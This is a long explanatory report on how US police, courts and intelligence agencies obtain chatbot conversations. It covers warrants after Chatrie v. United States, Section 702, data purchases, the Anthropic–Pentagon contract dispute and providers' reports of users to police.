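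The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had used an SCA court order, which requires less than probable cause, to obtain months of records showing which masts a robbery suspect's mobile phone had connected to. The Court held that obtaining seven days or more of these records was a search. It declined to treat them like bank records because they reveal far more about a person's life and because nobody really chooses to share them, since a phone creates them whenever it is on. McCutcheon (2024) argues that other provisions of the SCA are unconstitutional.

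### Chatrie v. United States

On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court took this further in *Chatrie v. United States*, by six votes to three. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, but footage appeared to show the robber talking on a phone, so they obtained a geofence warrant for Google's Location History, a service that recorded a user's position about every two minutes.

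Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. The police chose nine of them, and Google sent two hours of their movements. The police then chose three of the nine, and Google supplied their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the nine justices, held that the police had conducted a search. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to matter, but Kagan replied that the Fourth Amendment applies however much information officers obtain. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Location History, as only about a third of Google's account holders do. Kagan answered that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves choosing to use some app, and that they don't give up their privacy "just by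 doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

The Court left the warrant's validity undecided and sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, to determine whether each of the three steps had probable cause and a precise enough description. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have immediately ruled the last two steps unconstitutional because the police picked the nine and the three without returning to the magistrate. Chatrie's conviction will probably stand anyway. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the lower courts will admit the evidence because the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

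Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote for different reasons. He would abandon the reasonable-expectations test and the third-party doctrine, and ask whether the police had searched something that belonged to the person. Google's terms called the data "your information" and let Chatrie edit, export or delete it, so Gorsuch considered it Chatrie's property, much as a car still belongs to a driver who hands the keys to a valet.

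In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito said that Chatrie had voluntarily given his location to Google in return for a service, as the customer in *Miller* had done with his bank. He feared that the majority had left no clear boundary, and asked whether the police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Venmo payments or Google searches. He thought these "fall squarely within the third-party doctrine", but warned that the warrant requirement "might soon come for all forms of digital surveillance". Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but thought that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had voluntarily disclosed.

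### From locations to prompts

*Chatrie* applies almost directly to the location data in a chatbot log. If the nurse lets the app use her GPS position, OpenAI may hold records of where her phone has been. The SCA classes these records as non-content data, but the police should now get a warrant for them.

The majority's holding concerns only location data, so its reasoning is a better guide to how courts might treat prompts. Kagan called Location History a "personal journal" and compared it to the emails, documents, photographs and calendars that a user "reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers. A chat about whether to expose one's employer is at least as personal. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* predicts that the more data reveals about a user, and the more she treats it as her own, the more likely courts are to protect it.

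In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) warn defence lawyers not to rely on *Chatrie* alone. They would start from *Warshak*, because a prompt is something the user wrote and entrusted to a provider, and then use *Chatrie* to answer the claim that the user gave up her privacy by sharing it.

The government can still distinguish chatbots from email. The provider in *Warshak* carried messages to other people, whereas OpenAI's own system receives and answers the nurse's question. Alito imagined a travel agency that gives a customer advice in exchange for keeping a detailed record of his trips, and said that for most of the nineteenth century the customer could not have objected if a grand jury demanded the record. That agency resembles a chatbot more than a phone company. But Kagan reasoned that people do not really share their Location History with Google,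 because they don't want anyone else to look at it or use it. The nurse does want a computer to use her words, but she probably doesn't want an OpenAI employee to read them, and *Warshak* protected email even though the provider had the right to open it in some circumstances.

The panel of lawyers thought that users could also lose protection if they rely on layers of agents and outside plug-ins, because many companies might have access. Legal protection would then be weakest for the newest products, which also collect the most data. The panel's view also fits poorly with Kagan's refusal to grant protection "app-by-app, feature-by-feature".

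The argument that police need a warrant for prompts and replies is strong, and *Chatrie* made it stronger. The argument is weaker for data the company creates for its own purposes, such as a record of which advertisements a user clicked. Before the decision, Pfefferkorn expected that lower courts might read it narrowly, as many had read *Carpenter*. No reported ruling appears to have applied *Chatrie* to a chatbot log yet. Because investigators already get warrants, the question may not reach an appeals court until an agency tries to get a log without one.

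### The first known warrants

The Maine warrant, from September 2025, concerned the administrator of several dark-web sites that carried child sexual abuse material. The prompts the suspect described to an undercover agent had nothing to do with the crime. In one, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

The warrant identified the account by that prompt, its approximate date (18 April 2025) and ChatGPT's answers. According to the Congressional Research Service, it ordered OpenAI to disclose the user's names, login details, session histories and IP addresses for April 2025. Pfefferkorn, citing the journalist who found the warrant, says it also covered the user's other conversations and payment data. OpenAI returned a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The government has arrested a suspect.

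The FBI's warrant to xAI came from a stalking case involving harassing messages and swatting (making false emergency calls to send armed police to someone's home). The agents had already identified their suspect. They searched his home, he admitted to using AI, and the browser history on his Chromebook led them to Grok. They then obtained his prompts from xAI. The warrant is still sealed, so its legal basis is unknown.

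In a third case, *United States v. Kim*, the defendant learned of the warrant in time to object. Prosecutors in New York had charged Kim with securities fraud and wanted his ChatGPT records. His lawyers argued in June 2026 that the warrant was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would expose his defence strategy. Inner City Press (2026) reports that Judge Lorna Schofield first told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled. Suarez and Mieczkowski write that she then refused to quash the warrant but left Kim free to claim that particular chats were privileged.

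The Congressional Research Service describes a vandalism case in which police found the suspect's ChatGPT conversation on his phone, so they did not need to get it from the provider. The suspect had given officers his passcode and consented to the search. In the conversation, he asked about the consequences of smashing windscreens.

### Searching for whoever typed it

The Maine warrant was a narrow reverse prompt search. The investigators had good evidence that their suspect had typed the Sherlock Holmes prompt, and they could describe the exchange precisely, devoting five pages of the affidavit to ChatGPT's replies. Chatbots usually word their answers differently each time, even to the same question, so a long reply identifies a conversation much better than the prompt does. The warrant was very unlikely to expose an innocent user.

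In a dragnet search, police would start with a topic and look for the users who had asked about it. After a poisoning, they might ask OpenAI to identify everyone who had asked about a particular toxin in the previous month. The list could include the killer, but also students, crime writers and frightened parents. Pfefferkorn gives the example of an arson investigation in which police ask who looked up the address. Those people might include a party guest or a pizza delivery driver.

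Police already make such demands of search engines through reverse keyword warrants, which identify the internet addresses from which people searched for particular terms during a certain period (Fortune, 2026). In Pennsylvania, state police investigating a rape asked Google who had looked up the victim's name or address, and the answer led them to John Kurtz, a former prison guard. The state's supreme court upheld the warrant, but its judges disagreed about why, according to *Reverse Keyword Warrants Face Privacy Tests* (2026).

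Colorado's supreme court gave more protection in *People v. Seymour* (2023), a case about a fatal house fire in Denver. It held that the state constitution gives people a privacy interest in their search history. It also said that judges must examine warrants for search history with "scrupulous exactitude" because searches involve free expression. It still allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. Suarez and Mieczkowski argue that the concern about expression applies even more to prompts, in which people often work through their thoughts.

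Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, objects to the whole method in *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act* (2026). He argues that these demands search the data of hundreds of millions of people to find a few suspects. He thinks they probably violate the Fourth Amendment's ban on general warrants, which let officers search without a specific target, and that the SCA probably doesn't authorise them. He would ban them by default and allow only the types that Congress approves, starting with geofence warrants. Police would have to be investigating a serious crime and show that they needed the method, a judge would supervise each stage, and the law would cap the number of people police could identify. Under his plan, even the Maine warrant would be unlawful unless Congress later added prompts to the list.

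There is a good case for allowing searches as narrow as that one. The crime was serious, the agents didn't know the offender's name, and they had specific reasons to believe that one account belonged to the offender, as probable cause is supposed to require. A rule could require the police to quote a distinctive exchange, give its date and show independent evidence that the suspect wrote it. If more than one account matched, the provider could report how many there were without naming anyone, and the police would have to return to the judge.

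Whether this answers Ohm depends on when the search takes place. OpenAI presumably had to look through many conversations to find the one about Sherlock Holmes. If the Fourth Amendment covers only what reaches the police, the warrant affected one user. But in 2024 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in *United States v. Smith* that geofence warrants were unconstitutional general warrants, in part because Google had to search 592 million accounts to answer one. Gorsuch's opinion in *Chatrie* likewise counted it as a search when the government "compelled Google to rummage through" the data. On that view, even a very precise prompt would not make the warrant valid. The other justices in the majority did not decide whether reverse warrants are valid.

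Geofence warrants also show how quickly a new method can spread. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Much of the restraint came from Google, which worked out the three-step procedure with law enforcement. In Chatrie's case, the police at first wanted the fuller data and account details of all 19 people. They settled for fewer, Jackson wrote, "only because Google insisted on it". OpenAI's rule that a request must unambiguously identify the account could limit requests in a similar way, but it is a company policy that OpenAI can change.

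### Legal privilege

Parts of a log can be unusable in court even if police obtained it with a valid warrant. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. When officers seize files that may contain protected material, prosecutors often have a separate team remove it before investigators see the rest.

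Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing federal charges of securities and wire fraud, asked a court to protect his conversations with Claude (*United States v. Heppner*). FBI agents had searched his home in November 2025 and seized chats in which he asked Claude for reports on possible defence strategies, according to Akin's *Court Finds AI Platform Communications Not Protected by Privilege* (2026). The chats were on his own devices, so the ruling doesn't concern demands to Anthropic.

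Judge Jed Rakoff rejected both claims in a written opinion on 17 February 2026. According to the law firm O'Melveny, he found that attorney-client privilege did not apply because the chats were not confidential, and that they were not work product because Heppner had not created them at his lawyers' direction. Rakoff noted that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose user data to government authorities. He suggested the result might have been different if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude.

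He also wrote that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations they voluntarily disclose to a public AI platform. That reasoning looks doubtful after *Chatrie*, but the result could still stand, because a person can have a right to keep the police from reading something without a warrant but no right to keep it out of a trial once the police have one, as with a diary kept in a desk drawer.

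Other judges have given AI users more protection. A week before Rakoff's opinion, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over her ChatGPT exchanges. In June 2026 Justice Rhonda Fischer of the Nassau County Supreme Court, a New York trial court, quashed a subpoena for an OpenAI user's ChatGPT records in a private lawsuit. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reports that Fischer considered the records protected legal research and work product. In an earlier copyright case against OpenAI, a federal judge protected prompts written by the plaintiffs' lawyers because the prompts revealed the lawyers' thinking.

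These were civil cases about work product, which a party can sometimes create without a lawyer. They do not establish that a chatbot can take a lawyer's place. If the nurse asks ChatGPT whether the law protects her as a whistleblower, she should assume that prosecutors could use the answer. If she pastes in her lawyer's advice, the advice may lose its protection.

In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for the law to recognise an "AI privilege". He has said that people use ChatGPT like a therapist or a life coach, without the confidentiality that a doctor or lawyer would owe them. The argument has appeal for people who cannot afford a lawyer or a therapist. A defendant who tests a defence strategy on a chatbot instead of a lawyer creates evidence, whereas the same conversation with a lawyer would be confidential.

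Critics reply that a privilege keeps relevant evidence from courts and therefore needs a strong justification. Ira Robbins, a law professor at American University, argues that the existing privileges protect relationships with professionals who have duties to the people they advise. A chatbot has no professional licence or duty of loyalty, and the company behind it may use the conversation to train its next model. A broad privilege could also help OpenAI resist demands for chat logs in lawsuits against the company.

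Designing a narrower privilege would be difficult. Congress could limit it to medical or legal services that a licensed professional supervises, but that would exclude most of the conversations Altman has in mind. Those take place in general chatbots, where the same person may ask about a diagnosis, a divorce and tax fraud.

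## What can US intelligence agencies collect or buy?

US intelligence agencies can obtain a foreigner's chats from an American provider without a warrant for that person. To target an American, they normally need an individual order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and usually hears only the government. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, such as a spy, so a nurse who wants to expose her hospital would not qualify. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies, estimates that individual orders covered 606 targets in 2025. Of these, 49 were US persons, a term that includes citizens and permanent residents.

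### How Section 702 works

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) dates from 2008 and applies to foreigners abroad whose data American companies carry or store. Suppose an engineer in a foreign missile programme uses ChatGPT to translate letters from his suppliers. He has never visited the United States, but OpenAI has his letters on its servers.

Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask the surveillance court to approve a certification. The certification describes the kinds of intelligence they want and includes rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching the data. The court has approved certifications on foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since April 2025, the international drug trade. The court approves the rules but does not decide whether the engineer is a proper target.

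An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whom to target. She must explain in writing why she believes the person is a foreigner outside the United States and is likely to have or receive intelligence that fits a certification. If she cannot establish the person's nationality, she presumes he is foreign, according to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*. She then "tasks" a selector, such as the email address he uses to sign in. Justice Department lawyers review these decisions afterwards. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before.

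The government also sends the provider a directive, an order to help with the collection. The FBI collects the data that providers store and passes the raw data to other agencies. Collection can continue as long as the selector stays tasked, so OpenAI's 30-day deletion limit would do little to protect the engineer's new chats. The NSA can also copy traffic from internet cables in the United States, although encryption makes chatbot traffic hard to read that way.

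The NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center may hold the raw data. They must delete irrelevant information about Americans, and they generally replace an American's name with a generic label before sharing a report. They can usually keep unreviewed material for about five years, long after the provider has deleted its own copy.

When Americans communicate with a target, their words enter the database. *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702*, from House Intelligence Committee Democrats, says this happens only if a target is talking "to, or about" an American. The American is usually the sender or recipient of an email, but she may have no part in a chatbot conversation that includes her words. A target might paste in a letter from an American supplier, or connect a mailbox that contains years of her messages.

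### Does the law cover chatbot companies?

Section 702 almost certainly covers chatbot companies. It applies to an "electronic communication service provider", a term that includes both kinds of company covered by the Stored Communications Act (SCA), and a chatbot company is probably at least one of these. The term also includes any other communication provider with access to messages in transit or in storage.

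Congress widened the definition in April 2024 after a company, whose name is still secret, successfully challenged a directive in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court's *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* (2023) is heavily redacted, but emptywheel's *FISC Rules that [Redacted] Is Not Subject to FISA 702* explains that the court found one of the company's services fell outside the definition, and that an appeals panel agreed in 2023. The New York Times later reported that the case concerned data centres for cloud computing.

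The 2024 law expanded the definition to include any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or that may do so. Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists four exceptions: hotels and similar accommodation, dwellings, community facilities and places that serve food. Goitein (2026), who studies surveillance law at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the government could now compel help from "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations. Later legislative text, which the advocacy group Restore the Fourth reproduced in *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified*, refers back to the two court opinions, so outsiders cannot easily tell which providers the definition covers.

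The change probably makes little difference to OpenAI. It matters more for companies that support a chatbot's operation, such as the owner of the building that houses its servers. If courts decided that the SCA did not cover chatbots, users would lose its limits on disclosure, but the change could still allow the government to send their provider a directive under Section 702.

The agencies cannot legally demand everything a provider holds. ODNI says that Section 702 "does not permit bulk collection", and the 2024 law bans collecting messages that merely mention a target. A reverse prompt search therefore seems to fall outside Section 702.

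No published directive, court opinion or official statistic appears to show that the agencies have used Section 702 to collect chatbot logs, and the law lets companies report the number of secret demands they receive only in broad ranges. The agencies have probably tried. NSA slides that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 listed Google, Microsoft and Facebook among the companies that supplied data under Section 702, and all three now run chatbots.

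### Searching for Americans

Once the government has the data, an FBI agent can search it for an American's name or email address without a warrant. Since 2024, the agent has needed approval from a supervisor or a lawyer and must also write down the facts that justify the search. Searches about politicians or journalists require the deputy director's approval. The FBI may no longer search solely for evidence of an ordinary crime, except in a few situations such as a threat to life.

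These searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Supporters of the law cite the fall as evidence that the reforms worked. Goitein replies that the FBI has failed to track all of its searches, so the real number may be much higher.

The agencies say they need to act quickly on data they already hold. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that agents usually run these searches early in an investigation, before they could show probable cause. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a search to looking up a suspect's tax return, since the government needs no warrant to read what it lawfully has. It adds that the surveillance court has held four times that a search of this data is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment.

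Other courts disagree. A federal appeals court in New York held that searching the data has its own Fourth Amendment implications and must itself be reasonable. In February 2025, a trial judge in the same case ruled that the FBI should normally get a warrant, but let prosecutors keep the evidence after finding that the agents had acted in good faith.

The tax comparison is weak for chat logs because a taxpayer knows the government will read her return, while the American supplier wrote to an engineer and had no reason to expect OpenAI or the FBI to read her letter. But a strict warrant rule could stop agents from checking whether the engineer's programme was deceiving the supplier. An exception for people the government is trying to protect would partly meet that objection.

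Better search software would make long logs more useful to the agencies. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* infers from redacted court documents that the NSA and CIA now have tools resembling a search engine built on a language model. Such a tool converts each document and the analyst's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. An analyst looking for someone unhappy at work could find a conversation in which the user never used those words. The note argues that courts should ask when a human can observe the results, because software may process millions of messages that no analyst opens.

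### The lapse in June 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats had turned against renewal after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. Pulte served only briefly, but Congress had not renewed the law by early December.

Collection continues anyway, because the surveillance court approved a one-year certification in March 2026 and the law keeps existing orders and directives in force until they expire. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the last day as 17 March 2027. Providers must still comply, and they remain protected from lawsuits for doing so (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). A provider that refused now would probably lose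 in court, because in 2008 the surveillance court enforced a directive issued under an earlier law even though that law had expired.

If Congress does nothing by March, the government will generally need an individual order for each target whose data it wants to collect inside the United States. It obtained orders for 606 people in 2025 and had almost 350,000 targets under Section 702, so it would have to stop collecting data on most of them or find another way to do it. Two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have suggested drafting an executive order to fill the gap.

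The White House wants Congress to renew Section 702 before Democrats take control in January. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Stephen Miller’s GOP year-end agenda* that Miller, the White House chief of staff, listed renewal among six goals for the rest of the year. Some senior Democrats agree on the timing. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, warned that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702", according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Opponents such as Senator Ron Wyden want to wait because they expect to have more votes for a warrant rule in the next Congress.

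Supporters first planned to attach the renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter opposing this plan on 12 November, from a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union. By 7 December the Senate was preparing a larger package that might combine the renewal with the defence bill and government funding. House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. Rosenberg's *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (2026) found no clear path to a deal that day, with government funding due to run out on the Friday.

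*A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) repeats the government's claim that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. This suggests that agencies would lose a great deal if collection stopped. It doesn't show how much they would lose under a warrant rule, which would restrict searches for Americans but not the collection itself.

### National security letters

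The FBI can demand some account records without going to court by issuing a national security letter, a kind of subpoena for records relevant to an investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying. It can use these letters to get subscriber details and records of who contacted whom from communications companies, but not the content of communications. Separate laws let it use them to get credit reports and financial records.

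The FBI could therefore use a letter to help identify an account's user, but not to obtain the prompts. A chatbot company might also dispute whether the law applies to it, because the relevant section covers communication services and does not mention computing services, and it is unclear which kind of company OpenAI is. The FBI can forbid the company to tell the user about the letter, though the company can ask a judge to review the ban.

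According to ODNI, the FBI issued between 8,865 and 11,158 national security letters a year from 2023 to 2025. Each letter can contain several requests, and the annual number of requests ranged from 29,203 to 37,267. These figures include letters to banks, credit agencies and telephone companies as well as internet services, and do not show how many went to chatbot providers.

### Collection abroad and the foreign user

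The NSA usually collects foreigners' communications outside the United States under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. Collection under the order doesn't require court approval. The order doesn't let the agency compel OpenAI to cooperate, so the agency has to take the data itself, such as by tapping a cable or hacking a device, or get it from an allied service. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA and its British counterpart had copied data from links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. The companies responded by encrypting those links.

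The order may matter most for foreign chatbots. A Section 702 directive would do little to reach DeepSeek's servers in China, but those servers are an obvious target for American spies. It is not publicly known whether the NSA has broken into them. ODNI's annual report counts targets under Section 702 but not targets of this kind of collection.

A foreign user of ChatGPT has some legal protection, but less than an American. Under the SCA, American police need a warrant for a user's chats regardless of the user's nationality. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners abroad who have no substantial connection to the United States. The warrant rule now before Congress would cover only searches for Americans.

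A foreign user's main safeguard against US intelligence agencies is Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in 2022. It requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, whatever the person's nationality. It still allows bulk collection outside Section 702 for listed purposes, such as countering terrorism and espionage, when targeted collection would not work.

People in approved countries can also complain. A user in Germany would complain to her national data protection authority, which would pass the complaint to an official at ODNI. She can then ask the Data Protection Review Court for a review. The court can order the agencies to delete her data, but it will not tell her whether they had any. A user in Kenya can't use this process because her country is not approved. A president could withdraw the executive order behind these safeguards. European courts have examined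 the safeguards when ruling on transfers of personal data to America.

### Buying the data

Agencies also buy information from data brokers. The SCA generally bars a provider from disclosing the content of chats to anyone, but it lets the provider give non-content records to a private company, which can then sell them. The act also does not cover most brokers, or apps that collect the same information from users' phones.

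The agencies argue that buying commercially available data is not a search. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for location data it had purchased. The NSA confirmed in a letter published in 2024 that it buys records of Americans' internet connections. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concerned data that police had compelled a company to produce, so neither settles whether agencies need a warrant to buy data.

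An advisory panel told the Director of National Intelligence in 2022 that commercial data had become very valuable for intelligence work, and foreign governments can buy much of it too. The panel also warned that the data includes sensitive information about nearly everyone. The Director's office has since told agencies to add safeguards for the most sensitive purchases, but has not required a warrant.

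In December 2025 the security company Koi found that popular browser extensions were copying users' chatbot conversations and sharing them with a data broker. There appears to be no public record of a US agency buying those conversations, or of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google selling conversations to a broker. But if the nurse had installed such an extension, an agency might have been able to buy her questions about the memo.

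In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. It would have stopped agencies from buying customer records that they would otherwise need a court's permission to demand, and records that a seller had obtained by deception. The Senate never voted on it. The *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026*, a bill before Congress, would renew Section 702 with a warrant requirement and end the 2024 expansion of the definition of a provider. It also appears to revive the ban on purchases.

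### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

In 2026 the purchase of Americans' data became part of a dispute over who may set limits on the government's use of AI. The dispute was about what the Pentagon could do with Anthropic's models, and did not involve a demand for Claude users' conversations.

In September 2025, Semafor reported that Anthropic had angered White House officials by refusing to relax its ban on domestic surveillance for contractors working with federal law enforcement. Anthropic also had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude ran on classified systems. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to seek AI contracts that allowed "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

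The Pentagon said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it described as already illegal. It also said that a supplier should not decide how the military carries out lawful operations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the law had not caught up with AI. He wrote that the government could already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The Atlantic reported that the data the Pentagon wanted to analyse in bulk could include the questions people ask chatbots.

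*Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, by the privacy group EPIC, treats the dispute as evidence that the government wants to use purchased data to spy on Americans en masse. The evidence for an actual programme is thin, since it comes mainly from press accounts of a negotiation. But Amodei had a point about the contract, because if buying the data is legal, a promise to obey the law does not rule out analysing it.

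Talks collapsed on 27 February 2026. Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that endanger national security. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. It had not opposed intelligence work in general, and was reportedly willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA. Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead* points out that this material includes the communications of many Americans who were in contact with foreign targets.

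OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the same day. The terms it first published allowed lawful uses and relied heavily on existing surveillance law, including Executive Order 12333. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. It also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using its services.

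The revised wording covers the purchased data that Anthropic was worried about. How much it prohibits still depends on the meaning of "intentionally", because an agency looking for foreigners in a bought dataset could learn a lot about Americans without setting out to watch them. The agreement also restricts only the use of OpenAI's systems, so the Pentagon could still buy the data and analyse it with another company's model.

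## When do providers report conversations to the police unasked?

A provider can report a user to the police before any agency has heard of her. OpenAI referred more than 200 cases of possible violence to the authorities between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Providers report child sexual abuse material far more often, because American law requires them to. Whether they report a threat of violence depends mostly on their own judgement.

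### From an automatic flag to a report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides whether to report a user to the police. Software first examines what users type and upload, and how they behave. It includes classifiers, which are programs trained to sort material into categories, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and considers any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the account or send the case for a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against set criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and the user need not have mentioned a target, a weapon and a time.

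Most bans for violence do not lead to a police report. In 2025, OpenAI also did not automatically refer users to the police if they seemed to be a danger only to themselves, out of respect for their privacy, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. ChatGPT points these users to crisis services, and OpenAI may alert the parents of a teenager whose account is linked to theirs.

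Anthropic has published less about its threshold. Its privacy policy lets it share data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property" (Constantin 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). Its exception for government requests without legal process is narrower and covers emergencies that may cause "imminent physical harm or death". Brinsa (2026) objects in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic doesn't explain in its policies who decides, how fast, or what happens to flagged chats it doesn't report.

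On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its staff read them and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and she now faces a felony charge. The sheriff says she told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". The Florida statute covers threats sent in a way that another person may see, so her lawyer could argue that she wasn't writing to anyone.

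Six weeks earlier, a Claude user had claimed to own an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Brinsa, drawing on the San Francisco Standard, writes that the man sent the message on a Friday and that Anthropic called the police the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by 4 September. The four-day delay makes it hard to argue that the danger was imminent, unless nobody at Anthropic read the message before Tuesday.

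The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counts at least nine police reports that Anthropic filed that year over threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats in Claude conversations, and Anthropic gave police the users' identifying details even when its own security staff doubted the threats were credible. A company judging threats against itself has an obvious reason to report doubtful cases.

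### What the law requires and what it permits

Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house, runs the CyberTipline and passes reports to the police. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of children, and the provider must preserve what it reported for a year. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. Providers search for this material voluntarily, as the statute does not require them to.

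Federal law imposes no similar duty to report a planned shooting, but the SCA permits it. A provider may give the contents of communications to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. This covers both answers to urgent police requests and unsolicited tips, and no judge reviews the provider's decision.

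The permission is narrower than some company policies. It does not cover threats to property, so Anthropic would need another ground to report those, such as the user's consent or the Act's exception for protecting a provider's own rights and property. It also requires an emergency. OpenAI's test of "imminent and credible" risk follows the statute fairly closely. The company could lose the Act's protection if it loosened that test to include people who might become violent next year. The Act also defines a government agency as an American one, which may be why OpenAI sent a tip about a Brazilian user to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

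The European Union goes further, at least for some services. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, its law on online intermediaries, requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities of the member state concerned when it becomes aware of information that raises suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The service must also supply all relevant information it has. The duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are likely to happen.

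It is doubtful whether this duty covers ordinary chatbot conversations. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. Saved chat histories and uploaded files seem to fit that description. But the provider's own system generates the chatbot's replies, and the lawmakers had services such as social networks and cloud storage in mind. The companies' reports under the Act do not settle the question. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* covers ChatGPT Search, the chatbot's web search function, and Anthropic (2026) reports only on "certain features" of Claude.ai.

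If the duty does apply, it could require providers to report conversations of people who threaten nobody. If the nurse worked in Germany, her account of hidden infections might lead a reviewer to suspect a crime that endangered patients, and OpenAI would then have to tell the German authorities. The suspects would be her managers, but the relevant information would include her messages and perhaps her name.

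### The child-protection figures

OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports between January and June 2026, and Anthropic sent 15,079. In that period OpenAI received 146 government requests for content, so it made roughly 870 reports for each request. That ratio is a poor measure of how often police read conversations.

A CyberTipline report usually concerns a particular file and may contain the file, details of the user and information about the child, whereas a warrant can cover months of someone's conversations. OpenAI says that it may file several reports about one user or image and that its total includes supplements to earlier reports, so the total isn't the number of users reported. The two figures can also overlap, because police who receive a report from NCMEC may then get a warrant for the rest of the account, and the case is counted in both.

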